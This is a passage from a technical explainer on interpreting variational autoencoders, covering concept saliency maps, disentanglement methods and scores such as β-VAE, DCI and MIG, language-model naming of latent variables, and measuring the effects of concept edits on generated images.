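This result partly follows from how they chose the genes. They chose *Penk* because it is active in the granular cell layer, and the other 50 because the encoder represents them similarly to *Penk*. The vector should therefore stand for "active in the granular cell layer", and it would be strange if the map highlighted another part of the tissue. The map may not depend much on the gene. If the encoder were linear, the gradient of v · z would be the same for every gene, so even a gene active only in the outer layers would get a map of the granular cell layer.

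The experiment could still have failed, for instance if the VAE had lost the spatial pattern, so it is a reasonable check that the method works on data other than photographs. But it did not discover the layers. A harder test would be to apply the granular-layer vector to genes active elsewhere, or to make a vector from 50 random genes and see whether its maps look equally convincing.

### The decoder plays no part

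Deleting the decoder after training, or replacing its weights with random numbers, would not change any concept saliency map. So even a perfect map of the glasses in a photograph does not show how the VAE generates glasses, or whether it can.

Brocki and Chung's evidence about generation comes from separate experiments that do use the decoder. They add the smile vector to a face's encoding and decode the result, and they decode the three layer vectors to show what each looks like as a pattern in the tissue.

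### Maps for each latent variable

One can also make a map without choosing a concept first. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, make one for each latent variable, using a method they adapted from Grad-CAM, a popular way of explaining classifiers. Their method stops at the encoder's last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. This layer produces feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image the network responds to particular patterns. For the latent variable zᵢ and the feature map Aₖ, the weight is

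αₖ = average of ∂zᵢ/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

and the map for zᵢ is

Mᵢ = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

The map is bright where the feature maps that raise zᵢ are active. Dark glasses can still appear bright on it, because a dark object can cause strong activations inside the network. The map is coarse, however. The last convolutional layer in Brocki and Chung's encoder has only 4 by 4 cells, each corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels, so a pair of glasses might cover only a few cells. Using an earlier layer gives a finer map.

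The maps also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. Reversing the sign of latent variable 17 in both the encoder and the decoder doesn't affect how well the VAE works. But the weights αₖ also change sign, so the ReLU keeps the regions it used to remove, and vice versa. Two equally good VAEs could therefore give complementary maps for the same variable. Brocki and Chung's concept score doesn't have this problem, because v and z change sign together and their product stays the same.

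Liu and colleagues tested their maps mainly on anomaly detection. They trained a VAE only on normal images, added up the latent means of a new image, and made a map for the sum. With a VAE trained only on the handwritten digit 1, the map for a 7 highlighted its horizontal bar. In videos of a pedestrian walkway, where cars and bicycles counted as anomalies, they measured how well the maps ranked anomalous pixels above normal ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 random. The maps scored between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the layer. Subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the image scored 0.86.

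Results were mixed on photographs of products and materials with defects. The maps scored 0.98 for hazelnuts, slightly above the best competing method at 0.97, but only 0.74 for capsules, where the best competitor reached 0.94. These tests show that the maps can help locate unusual parts of an image. Because the anomaly maps combine all the latent variables, the tests do not establish that the map of a single variable correctly explains that variable.

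Liu and colleagues also used the maps during training, adding a penalty when the maps of two latent variables overlapped. On dSprites, this raised a standard disentanglement score from about 0.82 to 0.90. Disentanglement is the degree to which each variable responds to only one factor. But different factors can affect the same pixels. The edges of a heart show both its size and its position, so a size variable and a position variable may both correctly depend on them.

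Liu and colleagues' maps are not labelled with named concepts. *Attri-VAE* (2022), a model for medical images, ties certain latent variables to named attributes during training, then makes the same kind of map for those variables, so each map corresponds to a named attribute.

### Maps without any labels

The label-free map of Crabbé and van der Schaar works much like a concept saliency map, but it uses the photograph's own latent vector in place of the concept vector. Combining all the latent variables into one score saves computation. In the face VAE, scoring every pixel value for each latent variable separately would take 400 × 49,152, or about 20 million, importance scores per photograph. If the importance method is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum are the sum of the scores, one can apply it once to the combined score instead.

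The two choices of vector can give very different maps. Suppose a VAE has one latent variable for background brightness and another for glasses, and a photograph has the latent vector (2, 0.1). A background pixel has gradients of 1 for the first variable and 0 for the second, while a pixel on the frames has gradients of 0 and 3.

| Pixel | Label-free map, using (2, 0.1) | Concept map for glasses, using (0, 1) |
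|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Frames | 2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |

The background dominates the label-free map because the photograph has an extreme value for brightness. The example also shows a weakness of weighting each variable by its own value. In a VAE, zero is the average under the prior and does not mean that the variable is inactive. If a variable represented face width and zero meant average width, the variable would add nothing to the map for a face of average width, even if the encoder had measured the width accurately.

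Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the latent vector moved. They did this for an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits and an encoder trained on photographs, and ran the same test on heartbeat recordings. In each case, replacing the highest-scoring parts of the input moved the latent vector much further than replacing random parts. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, performed best.

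One could test a concept map the same way, by replacing pixels and checking whether the concept score falls, but the choice of baseline matters for dark glasses. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black frames again get a score of zero. The test could also miss them if it replaces pixels with black, because black frames would look the same afterward.

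Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared four encoders, one trained to reconstruct digits, one to remove noise from them, one to fill in missing parts, and one to classify them. The correlations between the encoders' maps were only moderate, ranging from 0.31 to 0.44. A map therefore describes one particular encoder, and a VAE trained with a different objective might rely on different pixels for the same photograph.

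### Newer ways of mapping concepts

Several newer methods combine concept vectors with maps, although they were designed for classifiers. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) computes a difference of means in a convolutional layer and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight for each feature map. To get the concept map, it sums the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU. The formula closely resembles Liu and colleagues', but the weights come from the concept vector instead of a gradient, so there is no backward pass in which a concept such as dark glasses could be lost.

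De Santis and colleagues also scale each map using the user's examples with and without the concept, so a bright area means that the network responds there about as strongly as it does to typical examples of the concept. A gradient has no such reference point. If the display stretches every gradient map to full brightness, some area will always look bright for the eyeglasses score, even on a face without glasses. In principle, the same method could work on the convolutional layers of a VAE's encoder, but the map would describe one of those layers and not the latent space.

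*ConEx* makes similar maps but computes the concept vectors from segmented parts of images, so that a vector for "yellow beak" doesn't also include the sky behind the bird. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows how the background can cause problems. In its map for the concept "building", large parts of the upper left corner are bright, possibly because the vector partly detects sky. The paper also notes that maps for concept vectors usually come from variants of gradient × input. The same kind of multiplication hid the dark glasses when the inputs were pixels.

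Other methods also use gradients, but of a different score. *CE-FAM* (2025) weights a classifier's feature maps by the gradients of predicted concept scores. *SALVE* (2025) does the same with the gradients of single features of a sparse autoencoder attached to another network, and takes the absolute value of the weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU. In a VAE, taking the absolute value would solve the problem of the latent variable's arbitrary sign, but the map would no longer show whether a region raises or lowers the variable.

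*MEDALLION* (2026) explains models trained without labels by finding which pixels determine an image's position in a low-dimensional embedding, such as the two-dimensional plots researchers use to display large datasets. To check the results on handwritten digits, it compares these pixels with the ones that matter to two classifiers trained on the digit labels. Close agreement would be encouraging, but disagreement would be hard to interpret because the networks might really use different pixels. This could be why the pixel-importance maps of the classifier and the autoencoders correlated at only 0.32 to 0.44 in Crabbé and van der Schaar's comparison.

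## Can a single latent variable be given a human name?

A concept vector for eyeglasses usually mixes many latent variables. It would be simpler if a single variable, say latent variable 17, controlled eyeglasses and could be named after them. The usual way to look for such a variable is a latent traversal, which takes the latent vector of a face, changes variable 17 in steps while keeping the other variables fixed, and decodes each version. The steps could, for example, run from −3 to 3, a range that contains about 99.7% of a latent variable's values under the standard Gaussian prior. If the decoded pictures show the same face with glasses gradually appearing, "eyeglasses" is a reasonable name for the variable, but the name is at best incomplete if the hair also turns grey.

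Unlike a concept saliency map, a traversal involves the decoder. But one traversal shows the effect on only one starting face, and the same change to variable 17 might do something else to another face. The ordinary VAE objective also gives little reason to expect a variable with one consistent, nameable effect, so researchers have tried changing it.

### The hope behind β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues introduced the best-known change in 2017. Their β-VAE multiplies the penalty in the VAE objective by a number β:

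L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, moving the mean of a latent variable from 0 to 2 subtracts 8 rather than 2 from the objective, so the model has to encode information more selectively.

To see why this might separate glasses from age, it helps to split the penalty in two, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) do in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty equals

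I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the mutual information between images and latent vectors, which measures how much a latent vector reveals about its image. In the second term, q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset. Since the latent variables are independent under the prior p(z), this term pushes them towards independence in the dataset too. Raising β increases the penalty on both terms. The hope is that a model whose latent vectors can hold little information will learn the most compact description of the images, and that this description will consist of the factors that produced them, with one variable for each.

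A drawback is that penalising mutual information makes the model discard details. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, therefore add weight only to the dependence between latent variables. They measure it by the total correlation,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(zₙ))

which is zero exactly when the variables are independent. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced β-TCVAE, splits the VAE penalty into mutual information, total correlation and a term for each variable's own departure from the prior. Each part could have its own weight, but the method raises only the weight on the total correlation. Another relative, DIP-VAE, pushes the variances of the latent variables towards 1 and their covariances towards 0.

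All these methods penalize dependence between latent variables, which suits dSprites and 3D Shapes better than CelebA, whose attributes are correlated. If one latent variable matched heavy makeup and another matched lipstick, the two would be correlated and the penalty would increase. A model with fully independent latent variables could not have exactly one variable for each of these names.

### Scoring the match between variables and factors

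Looking at traversals is slow and subjective, so researchers also use scores that compare each latent variable with each factor in a dataset. These scores can only be computed when the dataset's factors are known.

The DCI disentanglement score, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, measures whether each latent variable is useful for predicting only one factor. For each factor, one trains a predictor that uses all the latent variables as inputs, and records how much the predictor relies on each of them. This gives an importance Rᵢⱼ for every factor i and latent variable j. Dividing the importances of variable j by their sum turns them into shares pᵢⱼ, which add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

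Hⱼ = −(p₁ⱼ log p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ log p₂ⱼ + … + p_Kⱼ log p_Kⱼ)

where K is the number of factors and the logarithm has base K. The entropy is 0 if the variable is useful for a single factor and 1 if it is equally useful for all of them. The score is

DCI disentanglement = ρ₁(1 − H₁) + ρ₂(1 − H₂) + … + ρₙ(1 − Hₙ)

where ρⱼ is variable j's share of all the importance. Suppose there are two factors, glasses and age, and two latent variables:

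| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for glasses | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Importance for age | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − H | 0.53 | 0 |

Each variable has half of the total importance, so the score is about 0.27. The score is strict, since even a model made up only of variables like Variable 1, which is mostly about glasses, would score just 0.53.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which also comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, starts from the factor instead. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) describes the ideal behind it and similar scores as encoding each factor in precisely one latent variable. For a factor w, let a be the latent variable with the most mutual information about it and b the one with the second most. The gap for that factor is

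(I(w; a) − I(w; b)) ÷ H(w)

where H(w) is the entropy of the factor, the most that any variable could reveal about it. The MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors. If half the people in a dataset wear glasses, the entropy of glasses is 1 bit. If the best variable reveals 0.8 bits and the second best 0.1, the gap is 0.7.

The two scores can disagree. If two variables both carry 0.8 bits about glasses and nothing else, their DCI score is perfect, but the gap for glasses is zero. Both variables could be called "eyeglasses", but changing only one might not put a complete pair of glasses on a face. A single variable could also carry the most information about both glasses and age, with a large gap for each. The MIG would then be high even though "eyeglasses" would be a misleading name. Both scores need to be high for one variable to have one name.

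A low mutual information gap (MIG) is also ambiguous. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) analyses a simplified linear Gaussian model. As the encoder's response to the input shrinks to zero, the gap also shrinks to zero, because the best and second-best variables both become uninformative. A gap near zero may therefore mean that several variables share the information about glasses, or that the model has lost it. Raising β makes the loss more likely.

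### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the names

Suppose a VAE has only two latent variables, and a traversal of z₁ changes how heavy a person's glasses are, while a traversal of z₂ changes the person's age. Both follow a standard Gaussian prior and are independent. Now define two new variables by rotating the latent space by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) ÷ √2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. So u₁ and u₂ follow the same prior as z₁ and z₂. Geometrically, the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances.

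A second decoder can undo the rotation before it draws anything. It computes

z₁ = (u₁ − u₂) ÷ √2
z₂ = (u₁ + u₂) ÷ √2

and then does what the first decoder does. Both models generate every face with the same probability. But moving u₁ from 0 to 2, with u₂ at 0, moves both z₁ and z₂ from 0 to 1.41, so the glasses get heavier and the person gets older. Moving u₂ upwards makes the glasses lighter and the person older. Neither variable deserves a simple name, although the photographs fit this model exactly as well as the first one.

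Conversely, if the true causes of the pictures were u₁ and u₂, the model with separate variables for glasses and age would be the entangled one. People prefer that model because they have words for glasses and age, but the unlabelled photographs don't contain those words. Collecting more photographs wouldn't help to choose between the models, since both would fit even an infinite supply equally well.

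Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any prior with two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many transformations of the latent space make every new variable depend on every old one while leaving the distribution unchanged. The proof converts each variable to a standard Gaussian, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all the variables, and converts the results back to the original distribution. Choosing a different prior, such as a uniform one, therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

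The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, so it does not prove that every attempt must fail. Training may favour some of the equally good descriptions over others. For instance, the usual VAE encoder gives each latent variable its own standard deviation but cannot represent correlations between variables for a single image. If it encodes glasses precisely and age vaguely, rotating the axes would create correlations it cannot represent, so the original axes have an advantage. But this advantage comes from an assumption built into the network, and the axes it favours may not be ones people have names for. Limiting the kinds of decoder can also rule out some alternatives.

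Labels solve the problem more directly. With a few photographs labelled for glasses, one can see that wearers differ from non-wearers along z₁ in the first model and along a diagonal in the second. Labels can also steer training towards the first model. Weaker information may be enough, such as knowing that two photographs show the same person with and without glasses. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) recommends studying settings in which some labels or groupings are available.

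The concept vectors of the earlier sections still work after the rotation. Rotating every latent vector also rotates the difference between the group averages, and rotating two vectors together preserves their dot product. Each photograph's concept score is therefore unchanged, and so is the score's gradient with respect to the pixels. The possibility of rotation means that individual variables cannot be named without further information, but labelled examples can still locate a named direction in either model.

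### Twelve thousand models

To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with ten latent variables each. They used six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, and seven datasets with known factors, including dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained each method on each dataset with six penalty strengths and, for each strength, 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training.

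On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. So even if a paper shows one model with clean traversals, a user who trains the same design may not get one.

Without labels, the user also can't reliably tell which run disentangled the factors well. Reconstruction error, the VAE objective and similar measures showed no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one dataset did only slightly better than chance on another. With the same score, a model trained with those settings matched or beat a randomly selected one in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% on the original dataset with a new seed.

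Most of the methods made the sampled latent values less correlated, but the correlations between the encoder's means, which researchers usually use to represent an image, generally grew as the penalty became stronger. One version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between the means directly, was an exception. Someone who wants to know what latent variable 17 represents in a particular photograph would usually look at its mean, so the independence that most of these penalties enforce on the samples is only partly useful to them.

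### Six architectures and five datasets

These experiments date from 2018 and did not include CelebA. A more recent comparison does. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six architectures on five datasets with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs. One of the six was a VQ-VAE, the variant with a finite codebook. Besides CelebA, dSprites and 3D Shapes, they used SmallNORB, a set of 24,300 grey images of objects under different lighting and from different angles, and MPI3D, which consists of images of a robotic arm. Their average DCI scores were:

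| Model | 3D Shapes | dSprites | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| FactorVAE | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

On 3D Shapes, names for single variables look plausible. Several factors change within one row of the standard VAE's traversals, whereas individual rows of the β-VAE's change the colour of the object, wall or floor, or the scale or orientation. The standard VAE's DCI score of 0.67 is what the formula gives if each variable is equally useful for about 1.8 of the six factors, and the β-VAE's 0.81 corresponds to about 1.4. However, the β-VAE's MIG was only 0.17, the highest of the six models, so for a typical factor the second-best variable was not far behind the best.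 DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI score, though from only two of its three seeds, and a MIG of 0.09.

On CelebA, where Roy and colleagues used ten yes/no attributes as the factors, every architecture scored between 0.05 and 0.10, and no MIG was above 0.01. A model would score 0.10 if each latent variable were equally useful for eight of the ten attributes, and 0.05 if each were equally useful for nine. These results don't support naming any variable after an attribute. None of the penalties helped, and Roy and colleagues suggest this is because the attributes are correlated, while the penalties assume they are not.

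Correlation may also make the variables look worse than they are. A latent variable for how masculine a face looks would help to predict beards, lipstick and heavy makeup, so its DCI score would be low even though "masculine" would be a good name for it. But the standard VAE did no better on dSprites, where all the factors are independent, so correlation can't be the only cause of low scores. Roy and colleagues' models also had only ten latent variables, compared with 400 in Brocki and Chung's face VAE, and a model with so few may not encode something as small as a pair of glasses. A larger latent space might contain a variable for glasses, but the model would also have more variables to spread the information across.

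The results for β-TCVAE provide little evidence about that method, because Roy and colleagues set all three of its weights to 1. With those weights, the three parts of the penalty add up to the ordinary VAE penalty, so the model is a standard VAE apart from details of how it estimates those parts. Its scores are accordingly close to the standard VAE's throughout. The study's summary lists it as the best model on SmallNORB, where it tied with the standard VAE at 0.268.

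For MPI3D, the DCI calculation failed in several runs because some latent variables carried no information, so the comparison relies on other scores. The summary lists FactorVAE as the best model with a MIG of 0.079, but in the detailed results DIP-VAE-II scored 0.105, and β-TCVAE and the standard VAE also scored higher than FactorVAE. The ranking is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the standard deviation for DIP-VAE-II was 0.040.

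### How much a variable changes the picture

A variable can match a factor well and still have little effect on the output. To measure the effect, Roy and colleagues define the causal effect strength (CES) of latent variable i as

CES(i) = average of ‖D(z) − D(z′)‖²

where D is the decoder, z is the latent vector of an image and z′ is the same vector with variable i set to a chosen value between −3 and 3. The double bars with the square mean that one adds up the squared differences over all pixels. In effect, CES turns a latent traversal into a number. It gives the size of the change but not its nature, so a variable that adds glasses and one that slightly brightens the background could have the same CES.

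On dSprites and 3D Shapes, models with higher DCI scores had lower average CES. Going from the standard VAE to the β-VAE on dSprites raised DCI from 0.10 to 0.31 and lowered CES from 8.2 to 5.0. Roy and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and report that the two scores correlate at −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3D Shapes.

These correlations are based on only five models for dSprites and, judging by the reported p-value, four for 3D Shapes. One of these models, the β-TCVAE, nearly duplicates the standard VAE. The dSprites result depends largely on the β-VAE. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published averages is about −0.4. The correlations on SmallNORB and CelebA were positive (0.49 and 0.18) and not statistically significant.

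A separate experiment is more convincing, because it changed only β. As β rose from 1 to 16 on dSprites, CES fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with one dip. The dip may be due to chance, because this experiment used a single seed, and in other runs at β = 4, DCI ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 across seeds. Increasing FactorVAE's penalty eightfold had almost no effect on either measure.

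The likely mechanism is that a larger β penalises encoding information so heavily that some variables return to the prior and stop affecting the picture, while the remaining ones specialise. On MPI3D, two of the β-VAE's ten variables had a CES below 1, and its MIG was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the standard VAE. Roy and colleagues conclude that a β-VAE needs far more latent variables than there are factors. SmallNORB doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has only five factors, like dSprites, and the β-VAE still had a lower DCI score than the standard VAE. In a face VAE, a strong penalty could remove information about glasses before separating it from other features.

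CES can also be misleading for discrete latent representations. On dSprites, the VQ-VAE reconstructed the images best, but its average CES was 0.17. The VQ-VAE replaces the values it receives with the nearest entry in its codebook, so many changes to a single variable have no effect on the decoder. So a low CES doesn't mean the representation is unimportant to the output. The near-zero result is specific to dSprites; on 3D Shapes, the same architecture had a CES of 9.4, about half the β-VAE's. Roy and colleagues suggest replacing one codebook entry with another, which would test changes that the decoder can receive.

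### Letting a language model choose the names

Even if a traversal shows a clear change, someone has to put it into words. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, used GPT-4-vision, a language model that accepts images, to do this. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on handwritten digits, dSprites and 3D Shapes. For each latent variable, they decoded 11 values between −3 and 3 and asked GPT-4-vision to describe the pattern. It sometimes gave the wrong name, such as "background color" for a variable that changed the orientation of the wall, and it generally reported colour changes too often. When a variable mixed several factors, it typically named only one. Such omissions are the most serious error for concept attribution, because if a variable changes both glasses and age, a clear sentence about glasses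 would hide the change in age.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, developed the method further. For a VAE, it works as follows:

1. Set one latent variable to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 in turn, keep the others fixed, and decode the five latent vectors into a row of pictures.
2. Make a second row in the same way, but with another latent variable at a different value.
3. Show both rows to a multimodal language model, with a prompt explaining that they share a pattern of change despite other variations, and ask for the pattern in one sentence. The prompt allows the answer "No clear explanation".
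4. Repeat the question several times and compute the similarity between every two answers. The average is the certainty score.
5. If the certainty score is at least 0.2617, keep the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise, return "No clear explanation".

The second row is useful because a name should hold for more than one starting picture. The prompt comes from a formula for the property the VAE should satisfy. For β-TCVAE, the effect of one latent variable shouldn't depend on the others. LatentExplainer has other prompts for other assumptions, such as those of CSVAE, which has a separate group of latent variables for labelled properties.

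On CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA with 30,000 images, the method improved GPT-4o's descriptions of β-TCVAE variables. Zhu and colleagues scored the descriptions by their overlap with ones written by people. BLEU, which counts short word sequences found in both texts, rose from 11.09 to 29.93 out of 100. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, rose from 37.14 to 55.68 out of 100. Most of the gain depended on the prompt. BLEU was only 6.14, lower than for GPT-4o alone, when the prompt didn't explain that the two rows share a pattern, but it was still 21.95 without the certainty score. The gains were smaller for the other two language models, with BLEU rising from 9.54 to 12.73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 2.19 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

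Three annotators wrote the human descriptions after seeing the same images and prompts as the language models. The scores therefore measure how closely a language model's wording matches that of people given the same hint. GPT-4o on its own did not get the hint, so part of the improvement may simply come from adding it. If the images did not represent the variable well, the annotators and the language model could agree on the same wrong name.

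The prompt can also encourage such agreement. It states as fact that the variables are independent, but Roy and colleagues' results suggest that this is doubtful for faces. Because the prompt also states that the rows share one pattern, the model will probably look for one, even if the variable does different things to different faces. One of LatentExplainer's examples, from a β-TCVAE, describes faces becoming lighter in both complexion and hair colour. That description could fit a single factor, such as the brightness of the photograph, or a mixture of two attributes.

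The certainty score also doesn't measure whether a name is correct. A language model that tends to mistake rotation for a change of colour may do so every time and get a high score. Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2617 by comparing certainty scores with annotators' judgments of whether there was a clear pattern, using all the datasets on which they then evaluated the method. It is therefore unclear how well the threshold works on a new dataset.

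In the same study, GPT-4o also had trouble with detailed facial features, positions and orientations. Newer language models may recognise these better, but that would not separate variables that the VAE has mixed. To check a proposed name such as "eyeglasses", one could encode labelled photographs that the naming process had not used, and see whether the variable distinguishes people with glasses from similar people without them. One could also repeat the traversal from many faces, count how often glasses appear, and record what else changes.

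## How much does a concept change what the model generates?

To test whether an eyeglasses vector makes a VAE's decoder draw glasses, one has to add the vector to an encoded face and decode the result. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) did this with an eyeglasses vector computed from 1,000 CelebA photographs with glasses and 1,000 without, and a smile vector computed in the same way. It added multiples of each vector to other faces. Larger multiples of the smile vector gave more obvious smiles, and other facial attributes reportedly stayed the same. The evidence was a set of example pictures, which can show that some edits work but not how often they work or how much else they change.

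An attribute classifier can turn this into a measurement. It is a separate network that learns from labelled photographs and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely an image is to show the attribute. The effect of a concept vector v on an attribute a is then

Effect(a) = average of [Cₐ(D(z + αv)) − Cₐ(D(z))]

Here z is the latent vector of a face, D is the decoder, α is the step size, Cₐ is the classifier for attribute a, and the average is taken over many faces. If v represents glasses, the result is the intended effect when Cₐ classifies glasses, and an off-target effect when Cₐ classifies an attribute that should not have changed.

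Suppose the edit raises the average output for "glasses" from 0.15 to 0.75 and for "male" from 0.40 to 0.60. The intended effect is 0.60 and the off-target effect is 0.20, a third as large. The 0.20 could come from every face becoming slightly more masculine or from one face in five changing completely. If the edit made women look more masculine and men less so, the changes could cancel out. Averaging the absolute values of the changes as well would reveal this.

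The formula compares the edited face with D(z), the decoded but unedited face, rather than with the original photograph. VAEs tend to blur images, so a comparison with the photograph would count the blurring as an effect of the concept.

For very small steps, the effect divided by α is the directional derivative that TCAV uses. Roy and colleagues' causal effect strength also involves a decoded edit, but measures only how much the pixels change.

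*Adversarial Information Factorization* (2017) used an independent classifier to check for smiles in a VAE's images, an evaluation it described as new in the VAE literature. It tested images with the smile switched on and images with it switched off. For one version of the model, the classifier labeled none of the switched-off images as unsmiling. Testing only the switched-on images would have missed this failure, because a model that always generates a smile would score perfectly.

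### Unintended changes

The off-target effect on "male" may occur because the concept vector itself mixes glasses with being male. To limit such mixing, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced the CelebA labels for smiling and male before computing vectors for other attributes, much as White did for the smile vector.

The decoder can also learn to link two attributes. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with coloured handwritten digits in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023). They trained conditional VAEs, which receive the digit and its hue as additional inputs, and then changed only the digit. The hue after the edit was off by less than 2% of the colour scale when the training images had random hues, but by 10% to 14% when each digit had its own typical hue in training. Typical hues for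 consecutive digits were 10% apart, so the VAEs were often changing the colour along with the digit.

Resampling the training images to make digit and hue independent reduced the error to between 2% and 3%, but only when 1% of the images had random hues. Without those images, the error stayed between 6% and 8%. Balancing photographs of faces likewise can't help if the dataset has no women with glasses.

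A large intended effect is also easy to achieve if nothing else has to stay the same. Monteiro and colleagues tested a VAE that ignored the original image and decoded a random latent vector with the requested digit. It produced the right digit 97% of the time but did not preserve the original handwriting. Returning every image unchanged preserved the handwriting perfectly but gave the right digit only about 10% of the time.

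Real edits compromise between these extremes. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in CelebA-HQ photographs using a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables. When they kept all 42 of a photograph's latent variables, the smile edits had an F1 score of 0.848. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) When they kept only eight, the score rose to 0.933, but the faces changed much more. Even when the smile was meant to stay the same, the distance between the original and the decoded image rose from 3.7 to 20.9.

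*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) measured intended and off-target effects on eyeglasses in CelebA. It compared a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. All three models received attribute labels during training, so the results do not directly apply to concept vectors.

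| Model | F1 for glasses after setting glasses | F1 for glasses after setting the smile |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.810 | 0.938 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.981 | 0.883 |
| GAN | 0.891 | 0.957 |

The hierarchical VAE was best at setting glasses, but had the lowest score for keeping them unchanged when the smile changed. The second difference is uncertain because scores in the right-hand column have standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.06. Off-target changes are also common in medical images. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) changed the volume of one brain region at a time. For four regions, every model made larger errors on the attributes that should have stayed the same than on the one it was supposed to change.

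Whether a change counts as unintended depends on what one assumes about the world. Melistas and colleagues assume that age and gender influence beards and baldness, so in their framework, making a bearded man female should remove the beard. Someone who wants to change only one visible feature would count the lost beard as a side effect. Putting on glasses, however, doesn't change anyone's sex, so the rise in "male" is a side effect on any reasonable assumption.

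### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a similar quantity, but use it to explain a classifier. If f is the classifier, I an image and C a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images. The operator "do" means setting the concept by intervention and leaving everything else that determines the image unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, and these may differ in many other ways.

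Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with coloured bars. Suppose 90 of 100 horizontal bars are red and the other 10 are green, while 10 of 100 vertical bars are red and the other 90 are green. A classifier that uses only orientation outputs 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones. Its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8. But recolouring a bar never changes the output, so the causal effect of colour is zero.

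They trained a real network on bars with these proportions, and it learned to ignore colour, but TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. They suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation caused this score. Alternatively, the network may have had a tiny but consistent sensitivity to colour, since TCAV counts only the sign of an effect, not its size.

Researchers can recolour a bar directly but can't remove glasses from a photograph the same way, so Goyal and colleagues use a conditional VAE to generate the altered images. It takes the concept, the class and a latent vector as inputs. One version of the method uses only the decoder. It draws a random latent vector, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. The other version encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept reversed, and compares the classifier's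 outputs for the new image and the original, so it can explain the classifier's behaviour on a particular photograph.

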